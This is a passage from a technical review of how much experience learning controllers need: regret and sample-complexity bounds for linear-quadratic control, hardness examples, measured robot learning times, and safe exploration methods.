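Since 1/√t adds up to about 2√T over T steps, the regret is (2pc + q/c)·√T. It is smallest when c is √(q/2p), or 0.21, which makes it about 2.5√T. That is 250 units over 10,000 steps, or 1.3% of the optimal controller's cost, and 2,500 units over a million steps, or 0.13%. A probe that faded faster would leave b uncertain for too long, and one that faded more slowly would add more regret by disturbing the system than it saved by improving the estimate of b.

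If b were known, no probe would be needed, because the noise already moves x enough to reveal a. The excess cost would fall as 2.5/t and the regret would grow only as 2.5·log T, reaching about 23 units after 10,000 steps.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that such logarithmic regret is impossible when both matrices are unknown. Researchers had hoped it was possible in general because many simpler learning problems with quadratic costs allow it. The proof takes a system and its best controller and constructs nearby systems that behave identically under that controller, like the pair above. To have low regret on all of them, a learner must find out which one it is controlling, which it can only do by departing from that controller. For d_x states and d_u inputs, the regret has to grow as √(d_u²·d_x·T), apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling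 the number of inputs therefore doubles the regret, and doubling the number of states raises it by about 40%.

They also proved that certainty equivalence with random probing achieves this rate, provided it keeps refining its model. An earlier method by Dean and colleagues had regret proportional to T^(2/3). That rate follows from the same balance if the performance lost to model error is proportional to the error instead of its square. Ignoring constants, regret over a million steps would be 10,000 at the T^(2/3) rate and 1,000 at the √T rate.

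The theorem establishes how regret grows but does not give usable figures. Simchowitz and Foster bound the excess cost by 142·‖P‖⁸ times the squared model error, where P is the solution of the Riccati equation. For the scalar system, this factor is about 30,000, while the true factor for small errors in a is about 3.

### When the count explodes

The law gives a very large data requirement when the information is tiny or the sensitivity is enormous. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, give a simple example of vanishing information. It has two states:

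x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + α·x₂(k) + w₁(k)
x₂(k+1) = u(k) + w₂(k).

Without control, x₁ drifts further from zero as the noise accumulates. The input can correct x₁ only through x₂ and the coupling α. A controller must use the correct sign of α, because with the wrong sign every correction pushes x₁ further from zero.

If x₂ and the noise on x₁ both have variance 1, the standard error of the estimate of α after N steps is 1/√N. Getting the sign of α right with about 98% confidence takes 400 steps if α = 0.1 and 40,000 if α = 0.01. No finite number of steps is enough for every possible α, so a useful theorem has to assume a minimum coupling strength μ.

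A chain of such couplings makes the problem much worse. In the paper's main example, the input drives the last state in a chain, each state drives the one before it with strength μ, and only the sign of the final link to x₁ is unknown. An input reaches that link multiplied by μ once for every stage it has passed through. When μ is less than 1, little of it remains. For an algorithm to fail with probability at most δ on every system in the class, the number of samples N must satisfy

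N·σ_u² ≥ ½·(1/μ)^(2κ−2)·((1 − μ)/μ)²·log(1/(3δ)).

Here σ_u² is the upper limit on the average squared size of the inputs. The controllability index κ is the number of steps the inputs need before they can influence the state in every direction, which in a chain with a single input equals the number of states. With μ = 0.5, inputs of variance 1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 15 samples for κ = 3, 250,000 for κ = 10 and 260 billion for κ = 20. Stronger inputs reduce the number of samples needed, but actuators limit how strong the inputs can be.

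The exponent contains the controllability index κ, not the number of states, so the difficult cases are systems with a large index, such as long chains with few actuators. A robot with a motor at every joint can have many states and a small index. Tsiamis and colleagues prove a matching upper bound: if every coupling has at least strength μ, the number of samples is at most exponential in κ. If κ grows only as the logarithm of the number of states, the number of samples is polynomial in the number of states.

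Their chain is hard to learn partly because random disturbances act only on x₁. Noise on the other states would have provided some excitation without any input from the learner. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, removed this restriction and still found that the number of interactions grows exponentially, this time because stability is sensitive to estimation error. In their example, noise moves every state and the only unknown is how strongly the input acts directly on an unstable first state. One such number is easy to estimate to a given accuracy, but the accuracy needed for stability rises exponentially with the length of the chain.

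To show this, they take two systems that differ only in that number and prove that no single fixed feedback gain stabilises both if the difference is more than tiny. Suppose the first state triples at every step when left alone, the couplings are 0.5, and the noise and inputs have equal variance. For ten states, the tolerable difference is below 0.001, and the theorem requires about a million samples for 95% confidence. Each additional state quadruples the number of samples required. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, with 200 runs for each system size, the number of steps certainty equivalence needed to stabilise 90% of runs also grew exponentially.

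Learning in service can run into the opposite problem, where the system reacts too strongly to probing. Tsiamis and colleagues study a chain of integrators, in which each state accumulates the one before it, as position accumulates velocity. A small probe at one end builds up into a large movement at the other. They prove that the √T regret can include a factor of at least 2^((κ−1)/2)/(4√n), where n is the number of states. This factor is about 40 for κ = 20 and n = 21, and about 29,000 for κ = 40 and n = 41.

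### Partial measurements and Doyle's example

All these results assume that the controller measures the full state. Usually it has only some noisy measurements and must estimate the state from them. The standard solution for linear systems is the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which feeds the estimated state into the same kind of control law. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that an arbitrarily small change in the system can make such a controller unstable, even though it is optimal for its model.

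Lee and colleagues calculate how much data this fragility requires. They adapt Doyle's example to a system with two unstable states, only one of which the sensor measures, and an actuator of unknown strength. The parameter σ sets both the variance of the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. As σ approaches zero, the minimum of the control objective approaches a constant, so the problem remains manageable for an engineer who knows the system. However, the sensitivity H grows as 2,048·σ^(−3/2), while the information per trial levels off. Reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore multiplies the data requirement by about a thousand.

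A better sensor combined with a smaller penalty on control effort makes learning harder because the optimal design becomes very aggressive. The controller leaves one component of the state that is multiplied by 1 − √σ at each step, and the state estimator leaves an error that decays at the same rate. At σ = 0.0001, each shrinks by only 1% per step. An error in the assumed actuator strength couples the two, so one keeps driving the other. If the controller measures the full state, there is no estimation error, and the same reduction in σ raises the sensitivity only about tenfold.

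The paper constructs a stable variant of the original system with the same rate of growth, so instability is not the cause. Giving the learner a longer history of measurements, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, does not help either, because the lower bound covers any linear controller computed from the recorded data. An engineer can design for more sensor noise than there really is, which makes the controller less aggressive and more robust but gives up some performance once data are plentiful.

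The paper acknowledges that the example is contrived, but notes similar sensitivity in systems that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others, such as high-purity distillation columns. It also analyses a system that initially moves the wrong way in response to an input. As this tendency becomes harder to control, the excess cost from learning grows faster than the optimal cost.

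In another example, the sensor measures the first state plus s times the second. As s grows, the optimal cost levels off at 28, but the sensitivity rises in proportion to s and the information falls as 1/s², so the amount of data needed grows as s³. Raising the probe's amplitude a hundredfold multiplies the information by nearly 900, but the data needed still grows as s³. In cases like this, changing the sensor may reduce the data needed more than improving the learning algorithm would.

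### Learning with and without a model

A model-free method learns from the costs it observes, without estimating A and B. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares how well the two approaches predict the future cost of a fixed controller. The model-based method fits the closed-loop dynamics and calculates the cost from them. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits the cost function directly to the observed sequence of states and costs.

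With enough data, the model-based estimate always has the smaller expected squared error. For one family of systems with n states, its error after T steps is of order n²/T, while the model-free error is at least of order n³/T. Ignoring constants, a model-free method would therefore need roughly 12 times as much data to reach the same error on a system with 12 states. One way to understand the gap is that each step provides n new numbers for fitting the model, the components of the next state, but only one for fitting the cost function.

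Tu and Recht also compared methods for finding a good controller. They chose systems where the objective does not penalize control effort and the input can cancel the state in a single step, so that policy gradient, a standard model-free method, is certain to converge. Policy gradient needed more samples than certainty equivalence by several factors of the state and input dimensions. Common techniques for reducing the noise in its gradient estimates did not eliminate this difference.

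Better analysis and algorithms have since improved the guarantees for model-free learning. The first guarantee required on the order of 1/ε⁴ cost evaluations to bring the excess cost below ε, and a later analysis reduced this to 1/ε², as Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2024) recount in *Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. Their own algorithm needs about 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the three rates give 100 million, 10,000 and 100 evaluations. Other methods had already reached 1/ε, but they did so by testing two controllers from exactly the same random starting state, which is easy in a simulator and rarely possible on a physical machine.

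This is the same dependence on accuracy as the 1/N law for certainty equivalence, so the remaining disadvantage of model-free methods is in the constants and the dimensions. But Neshaei Moghaddam and colleagues assume that the algorithm starts with a controller that already stabilises the system, and finding one can take exponentially many samples.

Practitioners often expect model-free methods to eventually outperform model-based ones because they aren't limited by a model's errors. Tu and Recht's comparison can't test this, because both the true system and the model in their analysis are linear, so the model becomes exact with enough data.

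### How far the theorems carry over

Almost all these results assume linear dynamics, independent Gaussian noise and a known quadratic cost. Many also need a stabilising controller at the start, or a system that returns to rest before each experiment. None of them limits how far the state may stray during learning, and safety constraints can further raise the number of interactions needed.

Linearity is the assumption that the basic law depends on least. The law requires a finite list of unknown numbers, a cost that varies smoothly with them and enough data for the estimates to be close to the true values. A nonlinear robot model with unknown masses and friction coefficients can meet these conditions. Lee and colleagues cite work that uses the same combination of Hessian and Fisher information to choose experiments for nonlinear systems with full state measurements.

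The law fails when the model has the wrong form. The estimates settle on the values that best fit the recorded data rather than the true values, and part of the excess cost never disappears. In the scalar example, an estimate of a that settles 0.1 too low leaves an excess cost of 1.6%. Random error falls to the same level after about 80 steps, and from then on improving the model helps more than collecting data. In a variant of Doyle's example, Lee and colleagues assume a slightly wrong value for one part of the actuator's effect. The resulting permanent loss is proportional to H, so it grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

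Exploration is what changes most between linear and nonlinear systems. A linear system obeys the same equations everywhere, so random probing around one operating point eventually reveals its behaviour at every other, but a nonlinear system may behave differently in states that small random inputs never reach. Simchowitz and Foster point out that in general reinforcement learning problems, exploring by adding random actions to the current best policy can take exponentially long. For example, if a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and the learner sees no reward until the last one, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts.

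## How much experience do real machines need, and what reduces it?

The theoretical bounds are too loose to predict how long a particular robot will take to learn, so researchers measure learning time on hardware. They have cut it to minutes for some tasks, mostly by giving the robot knowledge from other sources.

### Measured learning times

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a real 12-motor quadruped to walk in under 20,000 control steps, which took 17 minutes of movement and 20 minutes in total. Earlier experiments with a simpler robot had needed 60,000 to 160,000 steps. All four runs on flat ground succeeded, and the robot also learned to cross a foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. These results contradict the argument, made by several research groups, that legged robots must learn in simulation because training on the machine would take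 too long.

In *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), the same type of robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in one hour, though the paper shows only a single run. A robot arm took eight hours to learn to move 2.5 balls a minute between bins using camera images. With *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robot arms, inserting a circuit board, routing a cable and moving an object each took 25 to 50 minutes to learn on average.

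Later experiments differ mainly in what the robot has at the start. Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (*Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*, 2024) gave a quadruped a model of its body's physics. Xue, Xu and colleagues (*WorldSample*, 2026) tested a robot arm on five tasks, from pressing a toaster button to moving a ring between pegs. They compared their method with HIL-SERL, a successor to SERL that lets a person take over the arm during training. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (*Mulligan*, 2026) chose three precise tasks and let the objects start anywhere in regions tens of centimetres across. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, 2026) trained a small humanoid to dribble a ball into a goal using only its own sensors. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (*Physical Atari*, 2026) built a robot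 that plays video games by watching a screen and moving a joystick.

| Task | Starting knowledge | Experience on the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped walking (Levy and colleagues) | Masses, geometry, a gait generator | 18,000 steps, 3 minutes | 0.98 metres per second on hard ground |
| Five arm tasks, HIL-SERL (Xue and colleagues) | 20 demonstrations per task | 56,000 steps, 83 minutes on average | 56% success |
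| The same tasks, WorldSample (Xue and colleagues) | The same, plus a pretrained video model | 23,000 steps, 64 minutes on average | 82% success |
| Inserting a pen, threading a nut, routing a cable (Ankile and colleagues) | 100 demonstrations per task | 250, 250 and 500 further supervised episodes, plus test runs | 76%, 72% and 34% success |
| Humanoid dribbling (Gao and colleagues) | 50 demonstrations, a ready-made walking controller | 7,000 steps, 62 minutes | Five goals from five test positions |
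| Six Atari games (Javed and colleagues) | None | About 600,000 camera frames, 5.5 hours per run | Scores rose on every game |

The ranking of these results can depend on whether experience is measured in steps or minutes. Levy and colleagues' robot took almost as many steps as Smith and colleagues' robot, but did so in three minutes because its controller acted 100 times a second instead of 20. The arm in *DayDreamer* acted only twice a second, so it took at most 58,000 steps in eight hours, fewer than the 72,000 that the quadruped took in one hour.

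### Getting more from each step

The simplest way to reduce interactions is to train on each recorded step many times. Smith and colleagues' robot stored every step, and after each new action it made 20 updates to its critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. This much reuse can make a critic overestimate rewards. In simulation, without protection against this, the robot needed about 30,000 steps to reach its target speed. An existing remedy that uses many critics cut this by about 5,000 steps, and normalising the signals inside one critic worked better. Reuse also takes more computation. The team's best program in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, could process only 7.5 actions a second, so they had to use faster software.

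A learned world model can also generate steps that never happened. Wu and colleagues' algorithm trains a latent world model on the stored steps, then improves the policy on thousands of predicted 16-step sequences. With the same hour of experience, a standard model-free algorithm learned to roll the robot over but not to stand or walk.

To limit model exploitation, Xue and colleagues keep the practice close to real movements. WorldSample slightly alters a movement the arm has already made, and a video model predicts what the cameras would have recorded. Another network labels the outcome as a success or failure. Predicted data make up at most 30% of the training mix, and a smaller share while the policy is still uncertain.

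On the task of inserting a block into a hole, WorldSample reached 95% success in 30 minutes with these controls. When it used the predicted data without them, it reached 86% in 69 minutes. HIL-SERL, which used no predictions, reached 63% in 60 minutes.

Practice in the world model does not replace the robot's own attempts. In the same comparison, a method that trained its policy only in the world model averaged 69% success, and 23% on moving the ring. The world model also needs data from those attempts. When Xue and colleagues adapted it using demonstrations alone, its predicted images were poor, because demonstrations cover a narrow range of actions and include few failures.

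The saving on the machine is also smaller than the cut in training steps. WorldSample cut steps by 59%, which Xue and colleagues count as a reduction in computation. They report a 23% reduction in physical interaction, consistent with the fall from 83 to 64 minutes. On the hardest task, moving the ring, the time fell only from 140 to 120 minutes, but success rose from 10% to 42%, so the benefit there was mostly a better policy.

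World models can also improve a policy first trained to imitate people. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. On the hardest task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, the robot still succeeded only 48.9% of the time.

### Moving the experience elsewhere

A simulator provides experience quickly and without damaging the robot. Smith and colleagues cite a walking controller that learned from 1.2 billion simulated steps and none on the real robot. That is 60,000 times as many steps as their own robot took. It amounts to about four and a half months of experience, which a suitable simulator can generate in a day. Engineers often vary the simulated masses, friction and terrain at random, hoping that the real values will fall within the range. They have to build the simulator and foresee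 the conditions the robot will meet, and the controller may fail in any condition they leave out.

Even a very accurate simulator may not match an individual machine. Javed and colleagues moved policies learned on one robot to a second, identically built robot, and performance fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. When learning continued on the second robot for two of the games, performance improved. A controller trained in simulation may also need some further learning on each machine.

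Experience can also come from recordings. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) presents a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its training data contain over 100,000 hours (more than 11 years) of real manipulation, recorded with handheld grippers. The model can then adapt to a new task with little data, but it succeeds on only 57.4% of attempts in RoboCasa365, a benchmark of household tasks. The previous best was 46.6%.

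Such a model can adapt without changing its parameters. *VLRLA* (2026) adds the robot's recent actions and their rewards to the model's input, so feedback from one attempt can influence the next. This improved success in simulation and on real robots, including on some unseen tasks. The model can adapt with few interactions on the new machine because it has already learned how to use such a history.

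### Demonstrations and corrections

Demonstrations contain complete successes, so the algorithm can start from actions that lead to reward, and the robot avoids a long random search for its first one. During training, a person can also take over when the policy goes wrong and show it how to recover.

This moves much of the work to people. In Ankile and colleagues' experiments, a person controlled the robot for about half of the recorded training steps. On Xue and colleagues' insertion task, people corrected the arm for about a quarter of the time with either method. Less of this labour is wasted if the robot is doing useful work while it trains. Ankile and colleagues report that the person and the robot together completed 98% of the training episodes.

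Fast learning often also depends on a narrow range of starting positions. One HIL-SERL experiment on clipping a cable varied the object's position by 4 centimetres and its angle by 10 degrees. In Ankile and colleagues' experiment, the nut could start anywhere in an area of 25 by 46 centimetres, at any angle. They also ran HIL-SERL on a simulated nut-placing task, where it finished at 94% success with a narrow range of starts and 2% with a broad one.

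With their own method, Mulligan, the operator reduces the labour by choosing where each episode starts. The operator first places the objects where the policy has just failed, then uses positions far from any tried before for the remaining episodes. When a correction would only teach the robot to recover from a mistake, the operator also demonstrates the whole task from the same starting position. On the pen task, final success was 42% with randomly chosen starts and 64% with Mulligan. It rose to 76% when a critic that had also learned from failed attempts picked the best of several proposed movements.

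### Known physics and a few unknown coefficients

Known physics leaves the robot less to learn. Levy and colleagues use the standard equation of motion for jointed bodies, which in simplified form is

M(q)·q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) = Bτ + τₑ.

The vector q holds the robot's position and joint angles, q̇ and q̈ are its velocity and acceleration, and τ is the motor torque. The masses M, the rotational effects C, gravity G and the motor arrangement B follow from the robot's design. The only unknown is τₑ, the torque from friction and contact with the ground. A network estimates τₑ from the last few measurements, and the equation then gives the acceleration.

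The equation holds for every posture, so the model can learn from data with less variety than a network that must learn all of the robot's dynamics. The researchers could therefore leave out the random actions that made the robot move erratically, and add randomness only during practice in the model. Their method needs accurate mass and geometry data. They also measured the robot's speed with an external motion-capture system, which a robot working outdoors wouldn't have.

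The number of unknowns can be smaller still. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) describes a drone controller that learns in two stages. The first uses 12 minutes of flight data from different winds to train a network whose outputs, called features, capture what the aerodynamic forces have in common. In flight, the controller adjusts only the coefficients that mix these features. For one component of the force, the model is

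force ≈ a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + … + aₘφₘ(x),

where x is the drone's state, φ₁ to φₘ are the fixed features and a₁ to aₘ depend on the wind.

This is fast because there are few coefficients to fit. When least squares fits m coefficients to N measurements with noise variance σ², the average squared error of the fitted force is about mσ²/N. Ten coefficients need 1,000 measurements to reduce this error to a hundredth of the noise variance, which takes ten seconds at 100 measurements a second. Fitting 10,000 unknown weights to the same accuracy would take almost three hours, and the wind would have changed long before then.

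In wind-tunnel tests at up to 43.6 kilometres per hour, the drone followed its path much more accurately than with the best existing adaptive controllers. The controller is also proven to be exponentially stable, which is easier to prove because its form of adaptation is so simple. However, its fast adaptation depends on having the right features. If a damaged propeller produces a force that no combination of those features can match, adjusting their coefficients will not remove the error.

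### Does learning still need many interactions?

For some tasks, the claim that learning needs many interactions now looks false. A small, sturdy quadruped robot can learn to walk on one kind of ground in minutes. A robot arm can learn a short task in about an hour if it has some demonstrations and the objects start in nearly the same place each time. A drone that already has suitable features can adjust to a new wind during flight.

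The claim still holds when the robot starts with little knowledge or must handle a wide range of conditions. Javed and colleagues' robot had no demonstrations or simulator to start with and used about 600,000 frames for each game. The cable-routing policy succeeded in only 34% of attempts after 600 training episodes. Ankile and colleagues also list the published budgets of other systems, including RL-100, which spent 31.5 hours of robot time and 1,890 episodes on placing and removing fruit for juicing.

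The amount of experience a robot needs also depends on how well its algorithm handles missing information. Gao and colleagues' humanoid often lost sight of the ball. A version without memory scored no goals in 7,000 training steps, while the version that kept predicting the ball's position scored nine. The abstract gives the learning time as 30 minutes, but the full run took 62 minutes.

Learning often still takes an enormous amount of experience, counting simulation, demonstrations and recordings from other machines. For a plant operator, the share collected on their own machine matters more than the total, because simulated failures are harmless.

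### Why minutes in a laboratory do not carry over to a plant

Published learning times usually leave out some of the work. Ankile and colleagues report minutes of recorded movement, and in the one session they timed, 104 minutes of movement took 5.2 hours because the operator had to keep repositioning the objects. Smith and colleagues' quadruped used a ready-made routine to get up after a fall, and they had tuned many of its settings in simulation beforehand. Their first reward also mistakenly measured speed in the direction the robot's body was facing, so the robot learned to dive onto its head. They could correct the formula and start again, but in a safety-critical plant the first such failure could be disastrous.

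Repeated attempts wear out equipment. The plastic gears in Javed and colleagues' first design wore out, and in one robot a plastic connecting part broke. After they fitted metal parts, the joystick wore out because the robot moved it too sharply. They then made the movements smoother and added a reflex that briefly cuts the motor torque when the current is too high. Only after these changes did the robots complete about 145 hours of learning without human help. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a failure can also leave a machine unable to continue the original plan.

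Short training also misses rare conditions. If a dangerous combination of load and temperature occurs on average once per 1,000 hours of operation, a one-hour training run has about a 0.1% chance of including it. The run would have to last about 3,000 hours to have a 95% chance of including it.

The success rates are also much too low. WorldSample's best result on any task was 95%, or one failure in 20 attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of completing 100 in a row is 0.6%. Further improvement gets slower because the policy produces fewer failures to learn from. At 99.9% success, an operator would see a failure only about every 1,000 attempts. Ankile and colleagues address this by restarting from the conditions in which the policy failed. Plant operators can seldom do that, because recreating the conditions would risk repeating the accident.

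## What does it cost to learn without breaking safety limits?

Most of the data requirements so far assume that the controller is free to try any action, which is not the case on an aircraft or in a chemical plant. Until there is enough data to identify the right model, the controller has to keep to actions that are safe under every model that is still plausible, and these may not include the actions that would distinguish between those models. For example, an operator who runs an ageing motor gently learns little about how much heat it can take at full power, but running it at full power to find out could destroy it.

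In some systems this only makes learning slower. In others it puts the best performance permanently out of reach.

### How a safe set grows

Methods for safe exploration start from a small set of actions known to be safe and enlarge it. The controller takes an action from the set, uses the result to rule out some models, adds the actions that are safe under all the remaining models, and repeats.

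*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) defines this loop exactly. U_k is the set of models consistent with prior knowledge and the first k measurements, and S_k is the set of starting states from which every model in U_k keeps the system within its limits. A new measurement can rule out models in U_k but not add any, so S_k can grow but never shrink.

Their smallest example is the system x(k+1) = A·x(k), which has no input and two states that must both stay between 1 and 3. The engineer knows only that the diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2 and the off-diagonal entries between 0 and 1. If every entry is at its maximum, the first state becomes 2x₁ + x₂, which stays within the limit of 3 only if both states start at 1. So (1, 1) is the only safe start.

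From there the system moves to (1, 2). The first row of A must therefore be (1, 0), the only permitted entries that sum to 1, and the second row must be (s, 2 − s) for some s between 0 and 1. Starting from (2, 1) is now known to be safe, because the next state will be (2, 2 + s), and 2 + s cannot exceed 3. The second state is measured as 3, so s = 1, and the two measurements determine the whole model. A plan fixed in advance could only have started from (1, 1) every time, so it would never have found s.

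For a linear system with n states, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that their algorithm either identifies A after at most n safe measurements or shows that no safe method can. By the same counting, the limit is n + p if the effects of p inputs are also unknown. Identification without safety limits generally takes as many measurements, so when safe learning is possible here, it needs no extra interactions. Safe learning is impossible if nothing is known about A and the state has to stay near zero. The only safe start is then zero itself, and a linear system that starts at zero stays there whatever A is, so measuring it gives no information about A.

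The count of n assumes that measurements are exact and that the operator can choose each starting state. If measurements are noisy, the number needed also depends on how large the movements are, because the information in a measurement grows with the square of the movement's size. Limits that restrict movements to a tenth of their usual size can therefore multiply the number of measurements needed by a hundred.

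When random disturbances act on the system, a control is only safe with a certain probability. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) presents an algorithm that runs each chosen control several times to estimate the probability of staying safe and the probability of ending in a state from which the operator can reset the system. For untried controls, the algorithm subtracts a margin for uncertainty from both estimates. Among the controls that still meet the required probabilities, it picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain, and it stops when none is uncertain enough to be worth trying.

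The method needs at least one control known to be safe, because otherwise the first action could be unsafe. It also needs resets, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues point out that a batch chemical reactor can often be reset only in its early phases, before irreversible reactions begin.

A safe set also stops growing at some point. In *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019) simulated a pendulum whose motor is too weak to bring it back from more than 60 degrees. The safe set grew as the data increased from 10,000 to 90,000 points, and further data made no difference. They collected the data with a fixed controller and increasingly large random disturbances. They tested safe exploration separately and left combining it with the growth of the safe set in a complete loop for later work.

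### Checking a policy against many sampled models

A nonlinear system has far too many plausible models to check them all. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check a finite sample of them instead:

1. Draw M possible models at random from a Gaussian process.
2. Before each episode, adjust every sampled model so that it lies within the range the data still allow.
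3. Among the policies whose predicted safety cost stays below a tightened limit in all M models, and which pass through sufficiently uncertain conditions, choose the one with the highest predicted reward.
4. Run it, add the new data and return to step 2. Stop when no safe policy would be informative enough.

If M is large enough, at least one sampled model is close to the true system with high probability, and the tightened limit covers the remaining difference. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected safety cost stays below the true limit in every episode and the algorithm stops after finitely many episodes. But their proof requires M to grow exponentially with the number of states. They find that far fewer models work in practice, though the proof doesn't cover that case. The limit applies to the expected cost, so an individual episode can still exceed it.

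The final policy is nearly as good as any that the algorithm could reach through a continuous series of safe policies, but there may be a better policy that it can't reach this way. Suppose a car has learned to pass an obstacle on the left, and every policy between passing left and passing right would make it hit the obstacle. Gradual safe changes will never lead the car to pass on the right, even if that route is faster.

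In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the method stayed within the safety limit throughout training and came close to the best reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car, which acts 60 times a second, to drive around a pile of tyres. Starting from recorded driving data, the method improved on its initial policy and stayed safe in all three runs, while the version using only an average estimate had higher collision penalties. The car used neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the experiment is evidence that the idea works on hardware, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

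### When safety leaves the learning rate unchanged

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) proves that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, regret under safety limits can grow at the same rate as without them, which is √T apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee for systems with several states was T^(2/3).

Their algorithm first finds the controller that would be best if the uncertain parts of the model turned out favourably. It then blends this controller with a safe one until the blend meets the limits even under a pessimistic estimate. As data accumulate, the blend needs less of the safe controller.

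The proof has three main conditions. The engineer must already know a linear controller that stabilises the system and meets the limits with a margin. Random disturbances must move the state in every direction. The engineer must also know an upper bound on the size of the system's matrices. The first two conditions ensure a continuing supply of information about the system, because the disturbances vary the state and the margin lets the controller add small test inputs.

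The guarantee is only that each limit holds with a stated probability at each step, so breaches can add up over a long run. Regret here is the gap from the best linear controller that obeys the same limits, so it leaves out any performance lost to the limits themselves.

### When the evidence would come too late

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) examines systems in which the safe actions stop being informative. The main example is a device that runs for T rounds. In each round, the controller picks a command u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. The command uses up θu² of the device's thermal headroom, where θ is the device's wear. The headroom starts at 2, never recovers and must not fall below zero. After each command, a sensor returns θu plus noise with standard deviation 1.

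Suppose the device is either healthy (θ = 0) or worn (θ = 1), and T is 1,000. A controller that knew the device was healthy would run it at full power and earn 1,000. On a worn device, the squared commands can sum to at most 2, so the best plan is to use u = 0.045 in every round, for a total of about 45. A controller that doesn't know which device it has must keep to this plan until it has good enough reason to rule out wear.

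Saligrama defines a commitment as the first action that leaves no safe way to continue under the alternative model. Here it is the first command that takes the sum of the squares above 2. If the device is worn, that command already breaches the limit, so the controller can't wait for the resulting sensor reading to justify the command. It has to rely on precommitment information, the evidence it can collect before it commits.

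Evidence is measured in nats, each of which multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by about 2.7. A command u supplies u²/2 nats on average. The squared commands can add up to at most 2 before the controller commits, so it can collect at most 1 nat on average. Saligrama caps the probability of a breach over the whole run at η = 1/T², which is one in a million here. To commit reliably on a healthy device, but with at most that probability on a worn one, the controller needs about log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

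The lower bound on regret follows in three steps. The safety requirement means that the controller can commit on a worn device with probability at most η. Before commitment, the readings from the two devices are so similar that the controller cannot behave very differently on them, so it will usually fail to commit on a healthy device too. Each time it fails, it gives up the difference G between the best reward and the most that a cautious run can earn, which is 955 here. The regret on the healthy device is therefore at least

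G·(½e^(−I) − η) − ζ,

where I is the precommitment information and ζ is a small correction for runs that breach the limit, about 0.001 in this case. With I = 1, the loss is at least 176.

This simple formula is loose. A sharper form of the same theorem shows that the controller can commit on a healthy device in at most 9.5% of runs, so it earns at most about 136 on average. With normally distributed noise, the best possible test is also easy to calculate. A controller that used all its headroom on two full-power rounds and then applied this test would recognise a healthy device in only about one run in 2,400, far below the 9.5% limit. It would earn more by staying cautious, which earns 45.

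### Why waiting does not help

At zero power the sensor returns only noise, so the controller learns nothing by waiting. Smaller commands don't help either, because halving a command quarters both the headroom it uses and the information it supplies. Each unit of headroom therefore yields half a nat, however the controller uses it.

A longer run makes the problem worse. Over a million rounds, the controller could earn a total reward of a million on a healthy device. The stricter risk limit raises the evidence it needs to 27.6 nats, but it can still collect only 1 nat before committing.

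Saligrama finds the same obstacle in a linear system with a quadratic cost. A constant disturbance pushes the state away from zero, and one of two inputs can cancel it. One of the inputs drains a hidden reserve, but the controller doesn't know which. If the useful input is harmless, the best controller uses it forever, but a safe learner has to stop using it before it could have emptied the reserve.

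Suppose the disturbance, reserve, maximum input and sensor noise are all 1, the state halves at each step when left alone, and each input is penalised by 0.1 times its square. The best controller's cost is then at most about 0.1 per step. Over a long run, a safe learner's cost exceeds the best controller's by an average of at least 0.7 per step, and continuing the run does not bring that average below 0.7. Hutchinson and colleagues' result does not apply here, because their controller measures every state and knows which quantities the limits apply to.

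The size of the loss in the headroom example depends on the healthy device having no wear. If its wear were 0.01, even a controller that knew this could earn only about 447 in 1,000 rounds. That is still ten times the cautious total, but both totals would grow as √T, so the loss per round would shrink as the run got longer.

### When the safe action is also informative

Safe learning is easier when the controller can repeat a safe action without using anything up and learns from it every time. Saligrama's example is a vehicle that repeatedly drives towards a wall from a distance of 1 unit and brakes as hard as it can. Its maximum deceleration θ is between 0.5 and 1.5, and it stops in time if its initial speed is at most √(2θ). Each stop gives a measurement of θ, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3.

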